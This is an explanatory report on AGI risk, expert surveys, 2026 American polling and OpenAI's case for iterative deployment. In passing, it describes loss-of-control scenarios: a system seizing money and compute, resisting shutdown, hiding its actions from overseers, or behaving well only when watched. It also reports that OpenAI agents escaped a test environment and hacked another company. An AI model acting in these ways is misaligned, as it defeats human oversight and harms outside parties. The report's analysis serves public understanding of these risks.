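# Public understanding of AGI risk: whether people should care about advanced AI now, and how developers talk about it

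## What is AGI risk, and what would it mean for the public to understand it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Frontier developers are the companies building the most capable AI models. The best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are working towards AGI or something close to it. AGI risk is the chance that such systems cause very large harm because people lose control of them, someone misuses them, or they concentrate power among too few people. Extinction risk is the part of AGI risk that covers humanity dying out.

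For decades, AGI risk was discussed mostly by philosophers, novelists and a small research community. In 2026 it entered ordinary politics. By October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A month earlier, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind had recorded public warnings about their own industry (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

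### The basic terms

A program that could do the desk work of an accountant, a lawyer and a software engineer about as well as they do would be on its way to counting as AGI, while one that only reads X-rays would not, however well it did so. Beyond that, companies define the term differently, so two that both announce AGI is near may not mean the same thing. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels instead of one threshold, and classed the chatbots of the time at the lowest level, "emerging" AGI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the phrase "powerful AI", by which he roughly means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

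Survey researchers have had to define AGI more exactly, and their definitions also differ. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, took AGI to mean AI that beats the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding definition, under which a commercial system must outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that surpassed the best scientists at research but could not run a hotel would meet Field's definition but not the institute's. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100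 that such a system exists, and, if so, expected it around 2050. A system could fall well short of this definition and still do great damage, so that date is not a forecast of when AI becomes dangerous.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Chess programs have been far better than grandmasters for many years, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have the same lead in engineering, persuasion, military planning and most other fields.

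Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Suppose a company trains a customer-service system to reduce the number of complaints, and the system learns to make the complaint form hard to find. Complaints fall, but customers are no happier. Misalignment is hard to catch because, according to Fortune (2026), it may not show until the system has more autonomy or ability.

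Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, in a repeating cycle. For example, a model finds a better way to train models, its developer trains the next model that way, and the new model is better at finding training methods. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could help design its successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the cycle can involve a whole research operation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers, not just one program rewriting its own code, as long as the gains from one round feed the next. By that definition, an AI that helps researchers write code is not yet an example, because its help may never lead to a sustained cycle.

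Recursive self-improvement has moved from theory into company planning. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that it was an abstract, futuristic idea "until recently". According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that AI systems may be close to building their own successors with little human input, and that this could raise the risk of people losing control. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

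### Three routes to very large harm

People lose control of an AI system when it acts against their wishes and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. In the usual account, a capable system with a misaligned goal would pursue it through steps that serve almost any goal, such as acquiring money and computing power or preventing its operators from shutting it down. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. If the system is also more capable than its overseers, it might hide its actions until they can no longer stop it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a more gradual version, in which "self-sovereign" agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks like autonomous corporations, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment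 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI then paused parts of its development. This intrusion fell far short of a lasting loss of control.

In misuse, an AI system follows the instructions of a user who wants to do harm. The most often cited example is an individual or small group with little training using AI to design and release a virus that only experts could once have made. The economics blog Noahpinion mentions suicidal individuals and doomsday cults as people who already have the will but lack the means. Misuse also includes cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. Dawn Song, one of the researchers who commented on *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote there that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software.

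AI could concentrate power in a small group even without a rogue system or a murderous user. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate, and AI that does their work would remove much of that dependence. The group that gains might be a government that uses AI for surveillance and repression, or a company whose systems everyone else has come to rely on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will have slid into authoritarian rule by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

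### How capable AI is, and how far the experts disagree

In December 2026 the strongest models write software, prove mathematical theorems, use other programs as tools and work coherently for many hours. The evaluation organisation METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes at a given success rate. Forecasters have struggled to keep up with this progress. On 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying experts on how far it would rise by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. METR's tasks largely involve software, so the results are a poor guide to how well AI would do very different work, such as running a school.

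Experts disagree sharply about where this leads, and the surveys are hard to compare because they ask such different questions. The newest, described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), found in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers could hold that view with very different estimates of the danger. The most recent probability estimates come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and others, surveyed in May and June 2026. They were asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. Much of the disagreement about danger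 may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Estimates for extinction would presumably be lower.

The extinction figure that people usually quote comes from a 2023 survey, in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question.

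*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) objects to the 2023 survey because an organisation focused on existential risk ran it, and because asking researchers for a probability hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by pointing out that four differently worded questions produced similar medians, three at 5% and one at 10%. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that one loaded phrase produced the result. It doesn't answer the complaint about hidden uncertainty, since a researcher with no real idea can answer 5% however the question is worded.

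O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked researchers to say in their own words what one thing most worried them about AI. Of the 4,260 researchers in their sample, 3,718 wrote something, and only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by careless or improper use, misinformation and jobs. More researchers (5.4%) named the public misunderstanding AI than named existential risk. The 3% is compatible with the other survey's 5% median, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about faked election videos. The 3% also understates concern about AGI risk in the broad sense, because the survey counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "power concentration" (3.9%) separately. The answers date from June and July 2024, which is a long time ago in this field.

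This division is not new. In the early 1970s, the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines ultimately taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) described that poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and ran their own in 2012 and 2013. Assuming that machines able to do most human jobs would one day exist, their respondents gave an average 18% chance of an existential catastrophe. The average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on general AI and 8% among the most cited authors in AI.

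Field surveyed 111 experts to find out what lies behind the split. They fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can always switch off and one that expected advanced systems to become agents with drives of their own. Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks overstated. Many barely knew the arguments, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suspects that unfamiliarity lowers concern. That may be true, but people who already worry are also more likely to read the literature, and most of the safety researchers in this small sample came from a single fellowship programme.

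### Five things "public understanding" can mean

If experts can worry about AGI risk without knowing the arguments, or know the arguments and stay calm, so can everyone else. "The public understands AGI risk" might mean that people have heard of it, think it possible, worry about it, rank it above other issues, or know how it might come about.

Ruth, a hypothetical 51-year-old pharmacy manager, hears on the radio in July that AI agents have broken out of a test and hacked a company, so she has heard of the risk. If someone asks her whether AI could one day wipe out humanity, she says she supposes it could, and she means it. It is harder to tell whether she is worried. She agrees that she is "somewhat concerned" when offered those words, then doesn't think about the risk for a month. Her list of problems the government should deal with starts with the price of medicines and her son's chances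 of finding work, and doesn't include AI catastrophe. Pollsters would say the issue has low salience for her, meaning that it ranks low among her concerns. She also doesn't understand how the harm would happen. She pictures a chatbot that comes to hate its users, as in films, and has never come across the idea that a system could do enormous damage without malice, by competently pursuing a goal that its makers specified badly.

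One newspaper could report that people like Ruth fear extinction from AI and another that they don't care about it, each citing an honest poll. The difference matters for anyone trying to change her mind. A news story about a hacking incident may make her more worried without changing her picture of the angry chatbot. A good explanation of misalignment might correct that picture without making her more worried, and could even leave her calmer.

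Knowing how the harm might happen is also the only one of the five that has much to do with understanding in the everyday sense, and it does not require agreement. An engineer who can explain each step of the argument for loss of control, but thinks the third step fails, understands the risk better than Ruth does. Campaigners who count only worried people as informed would miss this, as would companies that blame all worry on ignorance.

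### Whether the risk is real, and whether to attend to it now

Ruth might reasonably ask why AGI risk should concern her. Arguments about AI constantly confuse that question with whether the risk is real. An asteroid strike is a real danger, but most people have no reason to think about it this year, because astronomers watch the sky and a pharmacist's attention wouldn't help. A fire in Ruth's house this year is unlikely, but she still has good reason to fit a smoke alarm.

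Whether a non-expert should pay attention to AGI now depends partly on the size of the danger. It also depends on how soon decisions about it must be made, whether public attention changes what companies and governments do, what other problems that attention would crowd out, and how far people can leave the matter to those in charge. Ruth could accept the researchers' median of 5% and still leave it to others, if she had grounds to think that they were handling it and that nothing she did would make a difference. Even if she thought that figure was ten times too high, she could want her representative in Congress to ask questions about it, because a 1-in-200 chance of everyone dying is a higher risk of death than she would accept from a medicine.

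## What do people believe about the risk, and how much do they care?

Most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and roughly a quarter think it is likely to drive humanity extinct, but hardly any put AI among the issues that matter most to them. Most of the polling is American, and a good deal of it dates from September 2026, when senior people at AI companies warned publicly that the technology might kill everyone.

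### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked the most direct question, which was how concerned people were about the possibility that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It found that 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

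When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm, so that 73% cannot be read simply as fear of losing control of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The results are compatible, because someone can worry about both and still pick human misuse when made to choose.

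Politico's pollster, Public First, asked 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September how large the risk is. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Together they make up 63%, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. If the 17% meant what they said, they are far more pessimistic than most AI researchers, whose median estimate in the 2023 survey was 5%.

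Most Americans also want AI development to go more slowly. The 64% figure at the start of the previous section comes from a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the same survey, conducted from 24 to 28 September, only 8% thought development was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing (Reuters, 2026, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*).

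It is harder to say how many people would stop AI development altogether. When Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose continued development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

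The gap between the parties also depends on the question. Politico found that 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity from AI. The gap was wider when AP-NORC asked about pace, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI is developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap on seriousness. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

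### Whom they trust, and what they want done

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 3% trust them a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% not at all. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters do not trust these leaders to make decisions in society's interest. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

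Despite this distrust, about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People can believe that these leaders are afraid of the technology and still not trust them to control it.

People trust politicians little more. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped.

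Support for regulation is nonetheless very broad. In a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) found that 75% wanted AI to be more regulated, including 48% who wanted it much more regulated. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Pollsters add clauses like this to remind people that a policy has a downside, but for the majority who already think AI is moving too fast, a slowdown is a benefit. The 86% is therefore weak evidence of what people would give up for safety. Reuters/Ipsos offered a harder choice between developing AI safely and responsibly and keeping a lead over other countries, and 73% chose safety while 23% chose the lead.

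Some of the most quoted figures come from organisations that campaign for government oversight of advanced AI, such as the AI Policy Institute, which surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. According to its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Statements like these are hard to disagree with, and some respondents tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. The off-switch question also did not explain how such a switch would work, which researchers have not settled.

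The institute's forced-choice questions are more informative. It asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%, so both supporters and opponents of a ban could accurately cite the survey.

The poll's results by age are another reason for caution. The institute found that concern about AI rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over, while AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned than people over 60. The two polls asked different questions, but they also recruited people differently. AP-NORC draws its panel at random from the population, whereas the institute used online panels that anyone can join, which are known to be unreliable for young adults in particular.

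The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the unchecked development of superhuman AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should be built only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never. A year later, days before the midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

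### Expecting extinction without ranking it

The clearest evidence on how much people care comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an online magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue.

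Out of every 100 voters, 27 expect extinction, but only about 2 of those 27 rank AI among their top two issues. The other 25 rank two other issues higher. They make up about 93% of the voters who expect extinction, or between 89% and 96% allowing for rounding in the published figures.

Voters who think AI will probably end humanity seem hardly any more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue. If 6 voters in 100 rank AI and 2 of them expect extinction, then about 7% of those who expect extinction rank it (2 of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 of 73). With numbers this small, rounding could account for the difference. The 4 who rank AI but don't expect extinction must have some other reason, perhaps jobs or electricity bills.

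A voter struggling with rent and medical bills may still care about AI but leave it out when a poll allows only two issues. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October which issues were among the most important to their vote, and 35% included AI. EconoTimes reports that 85% included the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. The rise from 6% in the two-issue poll to 35% does not mean that six times as many voters came to see AI as important over the summer, because AP-NORC's respondents could pick more issues. Its percentages for these five issues alone add up to 337%, so the average respondent picked more than three. In both polls, AI ranks well below household costs.

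One likely reason is that people expect AI to affect others more than themselves. YouGov found that 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, while 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release with the same title as the September one, reports a similar pattern for jobs among 1,397 adults surveyed from 19 to 23 March. It found that 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of those in work were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

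Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares it with abortion in the United States, where polls understated how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Data centres offer some support for this. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac's business school says that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed largely the same people in February and March and again in June and July. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country slipped from 42% to 39%, well within the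 margin of error.

The comparison is limited because people can't see an extinction and then vote in response, as they can with a data centre or the effects of an abortion ban. They might learn from smaller incidents instead, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, one of Jain's colleagues at The Argument, worries that it will take a crisis.

People may also fail to rank extinction because they feel powerless or are thinking of a remote future. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up the film *The Terminator* and then told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Another possible explanation is that some people who tell a pollster extinction is likely don't believe it in the way they believe rents are rising.

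### How the wording changes the answer

The share of Americans who seem to fear extinction from AI can be almost three-quarters or one in twenty-five, depending on the question. The 2023 figures in the table below come from YouGov (2023) and Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that surveyed 2,444 adults in April 2023.

| Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
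| Politico, September 2026 | How big the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate; 37% significant or almost certain |
| YouGov, November 2023 | How concerned they are that AI will end the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain, May to June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | How likely AI is to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
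| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | How likely AI is to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Which of several causes is most likely to end humanity | 4% AI |

The polls span three years, so wording can't explain all the differences between them, but the last three results come from the same people in the same survey. Shortening the period from 50 years to 10 cut the figure by more than half. When people had to choose one cause of extinction from a list, only 4% chose AI, putting it behind nuclear war (42%), climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 25% chance will pick nuclear war, even if they also consider AI a danger.

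YouGov asks how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Rethink Priorities points out that a respondent might take this as asking how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Almost anyone could say they were concerned if they took the question to be about how bad it would be. To separate these meanings, Rethink Priorities asked about probability on its own and then asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. 72% said they worried only a little or not at all. That survey was done in April 2023, when AI was much less prominent, so the figure would probably be lower today.

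Describing AI differently can change people's answers too. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities left out that description and found that 48% did, though it also used a finer answer scale. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's phrase made people think of hostile machines.

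Poll results also depend on whether people can choose a middle answer. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, 55% said harm. Gallup (2026), which let people say that AI does equal amounts of both, found that 39% chose harm and 52% chose "equal". A newspaper could report that most Americans expect more harm than good, or that most do not, depending on which poll it used.

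### Did opinion move in September 2026?

Only a poll question asked both before and after September can show whether that month's warnings about extinction changed minds. In May, an Economist/YouGov poll found that 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in late September was 64%. Comparing these figures would suggest that the warnings calmed the public, but the polls asked different questions, so the drop may not reflect a change in opinion. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that repeated questions are scarce because most surveys measure opinion at a single point in time.

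Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. In September, the figures were 53% and 34%. The 2-point drop could be due to chance, since only a change of about 5 points would stand out in samples of this size. The larger change came earlier, when the share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March.

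Reuters reported that anxiety about AI had reached a new high. In its poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters first asked the question in March. That record covers only about six months. The poll's margin of error is 3 points, and if August's was similar, the margin on the difference between the two months is about 4, so the 3-point rise could be due to chance.

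So the two results hardly conflict, and they also measure different things. Reuters/Ipsos asked about AI's current effect on society, while Quinnipiac asked about its future effect on people's own daily lives. Someone alarmed by a researcher's resignation might well change their answer to the first question but not the second, since the resignation has no bearing on whether AI helps with homework or makes customer service worse. The Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September also suggests some increase in concerns, which YouGov described as "rising quickly".

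Quinnipiac's poll could detect a large enough change, as it did when opposition to a data centre in the respondent's own community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September. That increase can't be attributed to the warnings, because Annenberg had already found opposition rising by July.

The most relevant result, the 73% on human survival, can't be compared with an earlier figure because Quinnipiac's March release contains no question on the subject. Answers to the repeated questions show at most a small rise in general unease, and they don't show whether fear of extinction in particular grew.

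Over a longer period, the trend in public concern about AI is less dramatic than headlines suggest. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share saying so rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and was still 52% in June 2026. On YouGov's question about the end of the human race, 46% were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023, 43% that November and 37% in March 2025, after which YouGov recorded an increase. Fear of extinction therefore fell during two years in which AI became far more capable, so it does not simply follow advances in the technology.

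### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 25-country survey that Pew published in October 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea and a median of 34% across the 25 countries. Pew asked about AI in general, so South Koreans might be relaxed about AI at work and still fear superintelligence. Still, the contrast suggests that living in a rich country full of AI products does not automatically make people alarmed about AI.

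In Britain, YouGov tried an AI interviewer that let people talk about the subject in their own words. Misuse and online harms, such as fraud, scams and deepfakes, came up in 32% of the interviews, and ethics, fairness and social impact in 26%. Quinnipiac similarly found that more Americans worry about what people will do with AI than about what AI agents will do by themselves. The AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues also named malicious use most often.

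### What a poll answer says about understanding

Polls are good at measuring whether people have heard of AI risk and reasonably good at measuring whether they say it worries them, but much worse at showing whether they know how the harm might happen. In March, 14% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they knew a great deal about AI, and 19% said they knew hardly anything. Half of the first group were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of the second. Knowledge might bring concern, but respondents rated their own knowledge, and those who follow AI because it frightens them would rate theirs highly.

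People's forecasts suggest that they expect AI to make almost no progress in the next ten years. In April, YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at 22 kinds of work, and how it would compare in ten years. For scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better than professionals and 28% thought it would be better in a decade. The figures were 34% and 37% for creating software, and 12% and 14% for running a business. For translation, the figure fell from 47% to 45%. These answers are very hard to reconcile with expecting AGI, let alone extinction caused by AI more capable than any human.

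But when the Future of Life Institute gave people a short description of "expert-level AI", 49% thought it would exist within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The samples and dates differ, and people working through a long grid of occupations may stop thinking about each one, but the gap is still very large. The most likely explanation is that many respondents have no settled view of where AI is going and form one from what the pollster has just told them.

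Some opinions about AI do exist before pollsters ask about them. Annenberg compared the same people's answers across two rounds of interviews. Their answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. The correlation for how often they said they used AI was 0.66, so their general attitude to AI was about as stable as their reports of their own behaviour. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and views on that may be much less firm.

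## How have ChatGPT and other consumer products shaped what people expect of AI?

Many Americans have no settled view of where AI is going, but when they think of AI, they most often think of a chatbot. In February 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, Pew asked 5,119 adults which technology came to mind first when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, while about one in ten named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

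### From research preview to daily habit

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", a plain web page with a box to type in. Until then, mostly researchers and programmers had used language models, but anyone who could write a sentence could use ChatGPT. It had a million users within five days and 100 million within two months, according to *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. Weekly users reached 100 million in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, put the weekly figure at 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

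Those are the company's own figures, and they include people who ask only one question a week. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) gives a better idea of how much people in the United States use chatbots in daily life. It found that 49% of adults use them and 44% use ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier. Daily chatbot use is less common, at 24% of all adults, 31% of those under 30 and 7% of those aged 65 and over.

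About half of American adults never use a chatbot, and roughly seven in ten of those non-users say they are unlikely to start within a year. Some of them still encounter AI through search engines, which now put AI summaries above their results. Since 60% of adults read these summaries, at least 11% of adults must read them without using a chatbot.

### OpenAI's case for releasing AI step by step

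In 2019, OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company then expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, so it treated even weak systems with great caution. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Under this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, it releases successive systems to the public so that society can adapt gradually.

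OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, argues that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one, and that releasing weaker systems first makes the transition more gradual. It says early releases let people learn from experience what the systems do well and badly, give institutions time to adapt the economy and write rules, and let developers find and correct faults in real use "while the stakes are relatively low". Above all, OpenAI wants to avoid the world having only one chance to get AGI right.

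People seem to learn from experience, but slowly. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Americans still rate AI worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026. The share who think AI is a worse driver fell by seven points over those three years, and the share who think it gives worse medical advice fell by five. Most of the change was towards rating AI about as good as people, not better.

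Whether institutions adapt in time depends on how fast the systems arrive. OpenAI has since compared AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies built protections such as seat belts around it. That is true, but Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and federal rules did not require seat belts in new American cars until 1968. Pew found that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. This measures confidence, not government action, but it gives no sign that four years of ChatGPT have reassured people that institutions are keeping up.

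The claim about low stakes assumes that dangerous faults will appear early, in systems too weak to do much harm. Some do, as when a chatbot invents a court case and the user can check it. But early use would not expose a system that behaved well only while it was weak or being watched. OpenAI partly concedes this, describing what it learns from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also wrote in 2023 that an AGI able to speed up its own progress might bring major changes surprisingly quickly, even if the transition began slowly. In that case, years of experience with small steps would be of limited help in handling a large one.

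### The objection from competition

Releasing a popular product also gives rivals a reason to hurry. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023, when it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could one day outweigh the benefits of release. It promised to change its plans significantly if they did, but did not say how anyone would know.

Critics distrust promises of this kind. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares them to ExxonMobil pledging to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that learning from released products also benefits OpenAI commercially. OpenAI would therefore have had good reasons to release ChatGPT even if the safety argument had failed, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

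Competition for users has become intense. By February 2026 Google's Gemini had 750 million monthly users, and Elon Musk's Grok had gone from 1.6% of the app market to 15.2% in a year, according to Fortune (2026). CTV News reports that, because of its rivals, OpenAI reached a billion users later than it had expected, and that in July it cut the price of its cheapest new model, Luna, by 80%.

This is evidence of a race for customers, which is not quite the same as a race towards AGI. Google already had large language models in 2022 and might have released a chatbot soon anyway. The two races are connected, though, because revenue from customers helps pay for training the next model, and a company trying to match a rival's launch has less time to test its own product. The objection seems strong, although nobody can test how the last four years would have gone without ChatGPT.

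### What a chatbot reveals and what it leaves out

ChatGPT let ordinary people test whether a computer could draft a letter of complaint or explain a tax form. No government report could have shown so many people so quickly that AI had changed, and this is the most persuasive part of OpenAI's case. But people can also come to judge AI in general by the product they use every day. In YouGov's April survey, people expected AI to be hardly any better at most professional work in ten years. They might well answer this way if they were judging the whole technology by a free chatbot that makes mistakes.

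Suppose Ruth, the pharmacy manager, asks the free version of ChatGPT why her shop keeps running out of a common antibiotic. It quickly lists sensible causes, such as winter demand, late reordering and supplier delays, but it also recommends a wholesaler that closed years ago. Ruth spots the mistake and decides that AI is handy but needs checking, which is a fair judgement of that answer.

Now suppose her company gives the same problem to an AI agent, a system that can use other software and carry out a long series of steps by itself. Overnight, the agent writes a program to look for patterns in two years of sales and ordering records from 40 shops, and tests it on months of data it had set aside. It finds that one supplier sends short deliveries before public holidays, draws up a new ordering schedule and, if it has permission, places the orders. The agent may be wrong too, and if it has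 placed the orders, its mistake would affect 40 shops rather than just a sentence on Ruth's screen.

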